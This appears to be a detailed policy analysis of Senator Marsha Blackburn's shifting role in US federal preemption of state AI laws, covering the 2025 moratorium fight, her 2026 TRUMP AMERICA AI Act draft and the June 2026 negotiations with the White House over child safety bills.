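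These were largely the people Blackburn had meant to help, and without their support the deal was hard to defend. Zweifel-Keegan wrote for IAPP in July 2025 that the letter had apparently prompted her reversal, and reported that she abandoned the deal when Cruz refused to remove the disputed phrase.

Two conservative activists were pressing Blackburn at the same time. Mike Davis, a lawyer who ran the Article III Project, asked Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, for an hour of his podcast that morning. They urged listeners to call their senators about what they called "AI amnesty". Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times, Nguyen reported in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* for The Verge. Bannon said he also spoke to Blackburn that morning and told her his audience would support her if she backed out.

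Around six in the evening, Bannon announced on his show that she had done so. Her office confirmed it two hours later. At about nine, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the provision entirely.

Bannon and Davis gave themselves a lot of credit, and Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. But a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nguyen that the two men's account was basically right. In public, however, Blackburn's explanation followed the child safety groups' argument. She said that the current wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Axios (2025). Most likely, the groups convinced her that the exemptions would not work, and Bannon and Davis made it politically safer for her to break a deal that, according to Cruz, Trump had praised.

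### What she objected to, and what she did not

Blackburn's withdrawal statement is the best evidence of her position on preemption in 2025. She said states had to keep their powers until Congress had passed "federally preemptive legislation", and she named KOSA and a federal framework for online privacy. She objected to Congress limiting state laws before passing federal ones, but her statement treated a preemptive federal law as the solution. Unlike some of her allies, she did not claim that states should always have the final say on technology.

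She made the same argument on the Senate floor that night. She complained that Congress had passed neither online privacy legislation nor the NO FAKES Act, then said, "But do you know who has passed it? It is our States." In her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she described the states as "standing in the gap", which implies that their role would shrink once Congress had filled it.

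Her brief support for the compromise complicates this explanation. When she agreed to a five-year pause on Sunday, Congress had passed neither KOSA nor a privacy law, and the deal promised neither. In practice, then, she did not strictly require federal protections first. She was willing to let Congress suspend other state AI laws as long as those protecting children and creators survived. *Transformer* similarly suggested at the time that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme AI risks would have passed.

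Blackburn also differed from many of the people who celebrated the ban's defeat. Several of them wanted states to remain free to legislate on discrimination by algorithms, workers' rights and catastrophic risks. Blackburn had accepted a deal that would have suspended many such laws, and she never gave that as her reason for withdrawing from it.

### Did Blackburn defeat the moratorium?

Defeating the provision was harder than it looks from the final vote. Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they needed four Republicans, because three would only have produced a tie.

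Before the compromise, the moratorium's opponents appeared to have exactly four Republican senators on their side. The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as its most ardent Republican opponents. John Cornyn of Texas had concerns about it, and Jim Banks of Indiana said he was "torn". The moratorium was therefore already at serious risk of defeat, and Blackburn was one of several senators whose votes could have decided the outcome.

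Blackburn's deal with Cruz nearly saved the moratorium. Nguyen reported that on Monday morning it seemed to have enough votes to survive, even if Hawley and Paul voted against it. After Blackburn withdrew, Nguyen put the unofficial count, which leaves out Johnson, at 50 to 50. Then Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined Blackburn's amendment and gave it a likely majority.

The moratorium might have failed even if Blackburn had kept to the deal, since votes from Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins would have been enough without hers. But Collins publicly opposed the moratorium only after Blackburn had changed sides, and it is unclear whether Johnson would have voted against the compromise. Blackburn's reversal seems to have been the immediate cause of the defeat, but the other Republican rebels' votes were at least as important as hers.

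Trump's silence also helped defeat the ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had publicly supported a moratorium, and Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Whatever the reason, Trump did not publicly endorse the deal that night, so undecided Republicans had no instruction from him.

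Once the moratorium no longer had enough votes to survive, few senators still wanted to defend an unpopular provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested approving Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. He said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote and got one. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it. The 99 votes show that support had collapsed by four in the morning, but they are a poor measure of how many senators had opposed a moratorium the day before.

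The moratorium might later have endangered the bill in the House, where Greene had threatened to vote against the final version if it still contained the moratorium. The House passed the bill without it by 218 votes to 214, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Greene alone could not have changed that result, but if two Republicans had switched from yes to no, the bill would have failed on a tie.

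### The break with Cruz

Cruz was upset by the reversal and told the Senate, "In this body, your word is your currency." He said the compromise would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, naming China, several Democratic politicians, a teachers' union leader and what he called radical left-wing groups, but did not mention the Republican governors or the conservative activists who had spent the day working against him.

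In her reply, Blackburn admitted that there had been "problems with the language" and said she regretted that they had not reached a compromise. She thanked Cruz for his time but didn't apologize for changing her mind.

The dispute threatened the bills Blackburn cared about most. Cruz and Guthrie had both supported the moratorium. Cruz, as chair of the Commerce Committee, could decide when it would consider KOSA, and Guthrie had similar power in the House. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that by backing out she had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for KOSA and damaged trust in both chambers. Zweifel-Keegan thought that KOSA and the NO FAKES Act had become much less likely to advance in that Congress unless relations improved a lot.

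Some of these predictions came from people who had just lost the vote. A senior Democratic staffer instead thought the vote had exposed Cruz's weakness as chair and put pressure on Congress to write the federal rules that Blackburn had complained were missing. Blackburn said she remained "fully committed" to working with Cruz and the House committee on KOSA. The gloomier predictions were wrong about Cruz's committee, which approved KOSA in 2026.

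## How did she go from blocking preemption to writing a preemption bill?

Less than six months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, Blackburn announced a plan for "one federal rulebook" on AI. She later said Trump had asked her to draft it. The plan would have overridden some state laws, but far fewer than "one federal rulebook" suggests, and it would have put many more duties on AI companies than the White House wanted.

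### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in November 2025, this time through the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so lawmakers attach provisions to it that might fail on their own. Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, circulated wording that would override state AI laws, according to an Axios report cited by Adams (2025) in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Trump wrote that Congress could use the defense bill or "pass another bill".

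That same month, Guthrie's committee announced 19 child safety bills, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care. In *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage*, Toscano and Hayden (2025) asked whether Republican leaders were using the bills as leverage. They cited Politico Pro's reporting that Capitol Hill insiders widely saw the bills as a way to make child safety advocates stop resisting preemption. Toscano and Hayden worked at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They were open to narrow preemption in a separate bill, but objected to trading preemption for weak child safety bills.

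Blackburn also objected to the House's weaker version of KOSA. She said it would not make companies such as Meta put children's safety ahead of profit, in a statement that Toscano and Hayden quoted. In a December speech, which her office published as *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025), she said the duty of care had won the Senate bill much of its support. The bill had 69 Senate cosponsors at the time. Neither statement rules out that she would have accepted preemption in exchange for the Senate version.

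Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill in early December because their party had split over it, according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025).

### The executive order of 11 December

About a week later, Trump signed the executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. The full text in the Federal Register includes several other measures. In one, Trump told federal agencies to consider requiring states with objectionable AI laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while receiving discretionary grants. Cruz had similarly tied the 2025 moratorium to federal funds.

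Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it makes its chatbot less accurate to comply with a state law. Trump's example of such a state law was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. An FTC policy statement would not settle the matter, because a court would still have to accept the theory.

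The order also told Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Supporters of the order pointed to the child safety exception. But *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*, an analysis by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), notes that the exception covers only the recommendation to Congress. The administration could still sue a state or withhold money from it over a law protecting children from chatbots. Congress could also preempt such laws whatever Sacks and Kratsios recommended.

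### The four Cs

Trump's order said a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Blackburn calls her version the "four Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities.

After interviewing her, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that the resemblance was "no coincidence". It reported that she had discussed a national framework along those lines with Trump, who had recommended she work with Sacks. She had already helped defeat the moratorium by then, so the White House had apparently decided to bring a leading opponent into the drafting.

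Each word in the formula stood for a group that might otherwise fight preemption. Parents' groups and musicians had helped defeat the moratorium. Many conservatives believed chatbots were biased against them, and people living near data centers worried about their electricity bills. A bill that offered something to all of them would be harder to attack as a gift to technology companies.

Mike Davis, who had campaigned against "AI amnesty" in June 2025, promoted the same formula. In a statement from the Article III Project, he said Blackburn's bill delivered "exactly what President Trump directed" by protecting the four Cs, and he credited her with working "in coordination with" Sacks. Davis and Steve Bannon endorsed the plan when she announced it. Davis praised it for carrying out Trump's policy of ending the "50-state patchwork", so he had evidently not been objecting to preemption itself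 in June 2025. His statements do not show who came up with the four Cs.

### The December summary

On 19 December, Blackburn released a summary of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose full name includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". In her office's announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she praised Trump for asking Congress for federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty".

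The five-page summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, includes KOSA, the NO FAKES Act, a duty of care for AI developers, and a right to sue companies that train AI on personal or copyrighted data without consent. It also includes a housing fund for veterans and middle-class workers, and a rule giving American businesses first claim on advanced chips before companies export them to China.

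The summary lists only two areas of preemption, despite the talk of one rulebook. The bill would "largely" preempt state laws on digital replicas. It would also preempt state laws on how the developers of the most powerful models manage catastrophic risks, which would affect the laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would replace those state rules with federal ones on the same subject. Large developers would have to write risk protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

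The law firm Jones Walker thought the plan's most striking feature was the gap between its deregulatory purpose and how heavily it would regulate. The plan includes risk assessments, bias audits, training data records and several new kinds of lawsuit, which are hard to reconcile with Blackburn's statement to The Washington Times that technology policy "has to be light touch".

### The 291-page draft

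In March 2026, Republican leaders still thought they had to win Blackburn over. Sacks, Kratsios, Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson spent a week discussing how to add preemption to the House's child safety package, according to a Washington Post newsletter cited in PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). One idea was to include the NO FAKES Act to gain her support. So they were already discussing the basic trade of the June talks in March, but with the weaker version of KOSA.

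PYMNTS published that account on 17 March. The next day, Blackburn released the full draft of her own bill, which had 17 parts, or titles. "The president asked me to take a shot at drafting this", she said at a Senate hearing that day, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. When Roll Call asked about the draft, a White House spokesperson did not address it directly and mentioned only "productive conversations" with legislators. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said Blackburn had been working with the White House on the text and expected to keep negotiating. Trump probably encouraged her to write a bill, but there is little sign that the White House had agreed to this one.

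Much of the bill's text came from other senators of both parties. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had written the repeal of Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley supplied the GUARD Act and the provisions for reports on jobs lost to AI and a federal testing program. The rules on suing AI developers came from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Cantwell had sponsored the standards for identifying AI-generated content. The borrowed provisions gave Democrats some reason to negotiate, though a senator who likes one title of the 291-page bill may dislike several others.

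In December, Blackburn had proposed reforming Section 230, but she now wanted to repeal it two years after the bill became law. The new summary from her office, also titled *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, no longer lists the Homeland Security reports or the preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk. It keeps the testing program, which would bar developers from deploying advanced systems until they met the Department of Energy's requirements. Developers that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

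Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, called this "an extraordinary federal 'ask'" because the government could demand a company's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). In *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Duball quotes her as saying that no American regulator had ever required a company to hand over all its intellectual property in order to operate.

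### How the draft compares with the White House framework

The White House published its own recommendations two days after Blackburn's draft. They are only a few pages long and contain no bill text, so members of Congress could interpret many of them in different ways. But they conflict with her draft on several important subjects.

| | Blackburn's draft | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting children | Duty of care for platforms and chatbot developers; no AI companions for minors | Parental controls and features that reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation |
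| Checking ages | Government ID or another reasonable method | "Commercially reasonable" methods, such as a parent's statement |
| Training on copyrighted works | Not fair use without permission | Leave the question to the courts |
| Section 230 | Repeal after two years | No recommendation |
| Harm caused by AI | Officials and private individuals may sue developers | States may not penalize developers for other people's crimes |
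| Advanced systems | Mandatory federal program before deployment | National security agencies consult developers |
| State AI laws | Most remain in force | Preempt laws that impose "undue burdens" or regulate AI development |

Mitchell (2026) wrote in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* that Blackburn made developers responsible for safety while the White House made parents responsible. This is a little unfair to the administration, because the White House wrote in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies "must take measures to protect children" and that Congress should require them to build in some safety features.

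The main difference is whether a company could still be liable if it has the required features. Suppose a chatbot spends weeks encouraging a depressed 15-year-old to self-harm. Under a law based on the framework, the developer might comply by offering parental controls and displaying a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide. Under Blackburn's draft, the FTC could argue that a careful developer would have tested the chatbot on long conversations and fixed the problem. The family could also sue over a defective design.

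Technology companies feared this kind of argument because they could not know in advance how much care would be enough. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally skeptical of heavy technology regulation, warned of a "minefield of litigation" in *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026). The White House seems to have shared the concern. It advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. It did not name KOSA, but a duty of care is an obvious example of what it meant.

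Copyright left less room for compromise. Fair use allows some copying of protected works without permission, and AI companies rely on it to defend training their models on books, songs and articles. The copyright title of Blackburn's draft would declare that unauthorized copying for AI training is not fair use. The administration believed such training was legal and asked Congress not to influence the courts' decision.

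The two sides were much closer on digital replicas. The White House asked Congress to "consider" a federal framework protecting people from unauthorized AI imitations of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. That description fits the NO FAKES Act, though the White House did not name the bill.

Blackburn and the White House took opposite positions on immunity. Under Section 230, someone defamed on Facebook can sue the person who wrote the post but generally not Facebook. Blackburn wanted to end that protection. The White House wanted to stop states from penalizing AI developers when a third party uses their models to break the law, which the law firm Proskauer compared to a new form of Section 230. Under that proposal, if a fraudster used a voice generator to pose as someone's grandson and ask for money, a state could punish the fraudster but not the developer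 for the fraudster's crime. Blackburn's draft would let the victim sue the developer too, if the victim could show that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous. Proskauer noted that the White House framework also preserved general state laws on fraud and consumer protection, so it was unclear how much it would protect developers.

### Floor or ceiling?

The draft's preemption clauses vary by title. The titles based on KOSA and the GUARD Act set a floor, expressly allowing states to give more protection than the federal rules. The title based on the NO FAKES Act is closer to a ceiling because it would override state claims over digital replicas. That title makes exceptions for older state laws and for laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

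A general clause also exempts any "generally applicable law" from preemption. The same phrase had caused trouble in Blackburn's 2025 compromise with Cruz, but it matters less in the March draft because that draft does not suspend state AI laws in general. A state law specific to AI would survive unless one of the bill's titles overrode it or it conflicted with a federal requirement.

Leong therefore expected state rules on bias audits, automated decisions and transparency to remain in force in states such as Colorado, Illinois and New York. Barnes & Thornburg told its clients not to assume they could drop their state compliance programs. Outside digital replicas, Blackburn's bill mostly set minimum standards, so companies would have had to follow its federal rules as well as many of the state rules they already complained about.

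The White House wanted to preempt much more, and its framework protected state child safety laws less than Trump's order had implied. The order made an exception for state *AI* laws on child safety. The framework's exception covered "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal teenagers clearly fits the order's exception, but it may not fit the framework's because it applies only to AI.

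Mitchell called Blackburn's child safety rules a floor and the White House framework a ceiling. Her article quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican in the House, as preferring "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mitchell wrote that Houchin agreed with Blackburn, and the KOSA title supports that, since it would let states go further.

### What Blackburn said she would not give up

On 17 April, Mitchell reported that Blackburn had two non-negotiable demands, the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act. "The product design safety standard has to be there," Blackburn said. She expected "additions and subtractions" elsewhere and hoped to have a law by the fall.

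Her red lines did not include the copyright title, the repeal of Section 230, the new lawsuits against developers or even the NO FAKES Act. She may still have cared about these provisions, but by naming two parts of a 17-title bill as essential, she showed the other side where to ask for concessions. Her list left out most of the provisions that conflicted directly with the framework, with the duty of care as the main exception.

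Publicly, Blackburn played down the conflict. On 22 April, in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), she said her bill would accomplish the goals of Trump's framework. She listed six of them, from protecting children to training workers, but left out the framework's seventh part, on preempting state laws. She did repeat the call for "one rulebook".

The announcement included praise from record companies, authors, parents and AI safety groups. Nathan Leamer, an advocate for AI innovation, was less enthusiastic, calling the draft the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House framework. Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told Duball that the draft tried to please both the president and people worried about AI's harms, but ended up protecting industry interests. That criticism fits some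 of the research and innovation titles, but it is harder to apply to the liability title, which the industry had good reason to fear.

Republicans in Congress were divided over the same issues. A Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive products. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant", while Kat Cammack, a Florida House Republican, said it was not the "bombshell" people thought. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies predicted that House leaders would try to remove the draft's stronger provisions in exchange for broad preemption. He thought KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass if Congress separated them from the rest.

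By the end of May, senators were advancing the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act as separate bills. Blackburn had expected something like this in January, when she told The Washington Times that people would pick her draft apart and that "different pieces and different bills" would come out of it.

### Had Blackburn changed her mind?

Blackburn says she has always favored federal preemption. In the same January interview, she said her support went back to 2012, when she and Peter Welch, then a Democratic House member from Vermont, proposed an online privacy bill with "one set of rules" and the FTC as the only regulator. But she still thought it was a "really bad idea" to stop states from enforcing existing laws while they waited for Congress. She had made nearly the same argument on the day she abandoned her deal with Cruz.

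Her draft fits that position because it would have created the federal protections in the same law that limited the states, and it would have let states do more to protect children. She also kept rejecting the House version of KOSA, even though accepting it would have made a deal with her party's leaders easier.

Her response to the December order fits less well. In the order, Trump threatened to punish states for their AI laws before Congress had passed any protections, partly by making grants depend on a promise not to enforce those laws. Blackburn had opposed a similar condition in July, yet she praised the order for calling on Congress to act and did not object to the threats when she announced her plan. She may have thought the threats were unlikely to affect child safety laws, or decided that criticizing them would weaken her influence over the bill.

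She also changed how she described state laws. In July 2025 she said the states were "standing in the gap" for Congress. By December she was saying they had produced a "patchwork" that "hindered AI innovation", which was the companies' main argument for preemption. These views are compatible, but her emphasis had moved a long way toward the White House's position.

The evidence suggests that Blackburn changed her allies and her emphasis more than her basic position. She would have gained almost nothing from the moratorium in return for limiting the states, while her own bill included nearly everything she had asked for and limited them much less.

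## What happened in the talks of June 2026?

Blackburn and the White House negotiated for at least three weeks in June without publishing a text or announcing an agreement. Her office said the two sides were finalizing a bill, while the administration said only that it had been collecting opinions. By the end of the month, Democrats, House leaders and some of the president's staff were working toward different outcomes.

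### Two plans in one week

On 4 June, just before the talks became public, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill in the House with a different preemption plan (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the bill would require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents. It would also preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

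On 8 June, Axios reported that Blackburn was "spearheading" talks on another plan, and concluded that the House draft was unlikely to be the main AI bill in that Congress. Some coverage confused the two. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* described Blackburn's package as including a three-year limit on preemption, a federal center for AI standards and a duty on some developers to address risks before releasing models. The article cited Axios, but Axios had attributed all three provisions to the House draft. Blackburn's spokesperson also mentioned no time limit, so the three-year term is almost certainly a mistake.

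### The meetings of 8 June

On the day the Axios report appeared, the White House met separately with child safety advocates and technology companies. The Washington Post first reported the meeting with advocates. Politico described both meetings in *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026), relying mostly on anonymous sources.

The advocates came from four organizations. Two of them, the American Principles Project and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, are conservative. The third, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, had signed the letter that helped end Blackburn's 2025 compromise with Cruz. The fourth, the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN), is nonpartisan.

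Michael Kratsios and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, attended for the administration. Mitchell later named the other two officials as Walker Barrett, an adviser to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Sarah Gesiriech, the first lady's policy director. Zweifel-Keegan thought the mix of offices was a promising sign in a White House known for internal disagreements. No published list of attendees includes Blackburn or David Sacks.

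According to Politico's sources, the officials asked whether the advocates would support a package containing KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act. They also asked about preempting some state laws on children's online safety. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project said the officials called this a "baseline" and expected negotiators to add to it. The advocates asked for the GUARD Act or some other limit on children's use of chatbots, and Schweppe thought the officials were "receptive".

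Some advocates also pushed for narrower preemption. Schweppe said they had the impression that the plan would override most state child safety rules for technology, which they would accept only if strong federal rules on the same topics replaced them. Another conservative advocate, who was unnamed, considered preemption normal but did not want to trade a child safety bill for preemption that went beyond child safety.

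Parents whose children died after being harmed online had campaigned for KOSA for years, but the White House did not include them in its conversations. One of them told Mitchell this was "devastating."

Three people told Politico about the meetings with technology companies, and one of the three said that Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took part. The officials wanted to know whether the companies were interested in child safety bills paired with preemption. All four companies liked the idea of replacing state rules with a single federal standard, but they still disagreed about the App Store Accountability Act, which Meta supported and Apple and Google opposed. A technology lobbyist familiar with the meetings said the package was a surprise because the industry had raised concerns about the bills and the House seemed unlikely to support them.

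### How far had the White House committed itself?

Officially, the White House had no position on the proposals. An official told Politico that the meetings were "pre-decisional" and meant to gather feedback, and that "nothing was agreed to." Mitchell received much the same answer and published it on 17 June.

Both denials were about the meetings with outside groups, so they do not rule out a private understanding with Blackburn. Mitchell's sources said Blackburn had worked "hand in hand" with the White House on the bill. Schweppe said the officials at the meetings presented the two child safety bills as the core of what the White House wanted to promote. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, the offices involved had reportedly expressed support for both bills.

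These accounts are consistent if the aides had a plan they liked but Trump had not approved it. Mitchell's sources expected him to comment on the package early in the week of 15 June. By 17 June, the White House had not taken a public position.

Around this time, the White House agreed to back a different bill, from Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, three people told Politico. In return, Grassley would let Meta and Google send lower-profile executives to a child safety hearing instead of their chief executives. The Politico report is quoted in *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, a post by a critic of both versions of KOSA. If the report is accurate, the White House knew it could get something in return for its endorsement, and it had a reason not to endorse Blackburn's bills before settling what it would get for them.

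### Objections from supporters of preemption

Some of the earliest criticism came from people who wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objected on 10 June in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026). Ash Johnson, an ITIF policy manager, argued that combining the bills could "sabotage" the debate on each. Johnson wanted Congress to pass preemption by itself and keep working on the other bills.

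A week later, a commentary from the James Madison Institute called preemption on these terms "a Pyrrhic victory" because Americans would give up their freedom to speak online in exchange, and it urged the administration to reject those terms. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group quoted by The Next Web, also warned that the bills together would "fundamentally change the internet as we know it".

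The bills that were supposed to attract votes for preemption were also driving away some of its likely supporters. Democrats did not look much easier to win over. Trahan, who had her own preemption bill to promote, told Politico that everything she had heard about Blackburn's effort "sounded partisan" and that the effort had no chance of passing.

### Meta changes its position on KOSA

Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on 16 June, according to a statement by the digital rights group Fight for the Future quoted in *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. The group, which opposes the bill, linked the change to reports that KOSA might pass together with AI preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, both of which Meta had lobbied for. Mitchell reported the same explanation the next day.

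Meta's change of position worried some of Blackburn's allies. An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that if Meta was willing to accept the bill, it was probably not a version the advocate would want.

A source told Reuters that Meta had proposed new legal language in exchange for dropping its opposition, according to *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), which Insurance Journal published on 19 June. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, read the language as "clear-cut immunity" for AI and social media companies. She said it would end any lawsuits still pending when the law took effect. Both trial lawyers and the parents and school districts bringing such lawsuits had an interest in allowing them to continue.

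If the source was right, Meta was making immunity a condition of its cooperation. Blackburn's office did not list any such immunity among the package's contents. It would have fitted badly with her argument, since she said on 17 June that the verdicts against social media companies had helped show them that they have a responsibility to consumers.

### Blackburn promises a text

Blackburn made that remark in a speech at the USA AI Summit in Washington, where she took no questions. MLex reported that the text of the bill could be released as soon as the following week. She said she was working on it with Sacks and Kratsios and that it would include KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. The Federal Trade Commission would do much of the enforcement. On preemption, she said "we've struck a good balance", which sounds as if the matter was already settled.

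MLex called the bill the "Trump America AI Act", the name of the much larger draft Blackburn had released in March. Blackburn described it using all four of her "Cs", including conservatives. Her spokesperson had left conservatives out on 8 June, and Zweifel-Keegan had noticed that alleged bias against them in AI models was missing. On 17 June, Blackburn named bias in AI training among the subjects on which she said states could no longer legislate.

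The package may have grown, or the spokesperson may have listed only its main bills while Blackburn was giving her usual speech about the larger plan. No text had been published, so nobody outside the talks could tell which was true.

### What was in the package?

All the accounts agree on KOSA, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | Blackburn's spokesperson, 8 June | Participants in the 8 June meeting with advocates | Blackburn's speech, 17 June | Mitchell's two sources, 17 June |
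|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA | Senate version | Included | Included | Senate version |
| Age checks | "Age verification requirements" | App Store Accountability Act | Not mentioned in reports | App Store Accountability Act |
| NO FAKES Act | Included | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| GUARD Act | Not mentioned | Requested by advocates | Not mentioned in reports | Advocates still asking for it |
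| Bias in AI models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The accounts of the age checks may differ only in wording. Blackburn's spokesperson did not name a bill, but the App Store Accountability Act appears in both accounts from anonymous sources, and officials reportedly included app stores among the five points they showed advocates. But the James Madison Institute still called the package's contents "rumored" on 17 June, and "age verification requirements" could cover other bills. Child safety groups were pressing for the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography websites check visitors' ages. Many conservatives preferred a similar bill from Jim Banks of Indiana because they thought the House had weakened the SCREEN Act. One of Mitchell's sources thought adding the SCREEN Act would make the package easier to pass, since Democrats would not want to vote against a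 popular measure.

The NO FAKES Act does not appear in accounts of the meeting with advocates, probably because the attendees had come to discuss children. Blackburn and her office named it both times, so she almost certainly wanted it included.

The GUARD Act's absence from the package is harder to explain. Blackburn had treated the act as non-negotiable in April, yet two months later child safety groups were still asking for it to be added. She may have planned to pass it separately, since it was already out of committee. But without it, a package meant to limit state AI laws would have done little about chatbots, the AI product that worried parents most.

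### The talks run into trouble

The following week, on 22 June, leaders of both parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced a deal on a rival bill, the KIDS Act, whose version of KOSA has no duty of care. Blackburn's text did not come out that week. On 24 June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* cited sources who said her negotiation was proving difficult. The House and Senate were far apart on important provisions, and child safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws.

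The White House was also divided over how many state AI laws the deal should override. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies had told Mitchell a week earlier that some White House officials still wanted a "maximalist approach", which his organization would oppose. This disagreement would help explain why the White House had no public position, and why the text was late even though Blackburn had described the balance on preemption as settled.

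Blackburn responded to the House bill with a statement defending the duty of care. She said she was grateful that the White House had "signaled its support" for it. This was the most specific claim anyone made in June about the administration's position. If true, it was a large concession, because the White House had warned in March against "open-ended liability". But Axios reported no confirmation from the White House, and Blackburn may have thanked the administration publicly partly to make it harder for the White House to back out.

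Meanwhile, other senators were looking for ways to pass child safety laws without her package. Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, filed several bills as amendments to the annual defense bill. One, the DEFIANCE Act, targets sexually explicit deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Another, the STOP CSAM Act, would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. The Senate would still have to take up and adopt the amendments, but they did not depend on an agreement about state AI laws.

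On 26 June Blackburn lost some of the Democratic support she needed most. Blumenthal said preemption should not be part of the legislation, "period", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). He also wanted to stop the White House from forming an alliance with big technology companies on the issue. Cantwell said child safety did not need to be tied to "bad AI policy". They were speaking on a call about the House bill, so they could still have changed their minds after seeing Blackburn's text. But Blumenthal had coauthored KOSA, and if he would not accept the trade, it was hard to see which Democrats would.

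The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June. That day, Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026) still described Blackburn as working with the White House on her own package. The week she had hoped to release it had passed, and neither Politico nor Axios mentioned a published text. Punchbowl News, cited in *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, reported that Ted Cruz, whose committee would have to approve KOSA, was now preparing his own package combining child safety bills with AI preemption. Cantwell said nobody on the committee knew what was in Cruz's package, probably not even the Republicans.

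## Which state laws would the package have overridden?

The package posed the greatest risk to state laws protecting children online and probably the least to state laws on the most powerful AI models. Its other effects depended on wording that nobody outside the talks had seen. Blackburn said on 17 June that the details could emerge as soon as the following week, but she does not appear to have published a text. On 21 July, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) still described a proposal under discussion that lacked Trump's final endorsement. The best remaining evidence is three descriptions of the package and the published bills meant to go into it.

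### What counts as the same subject?

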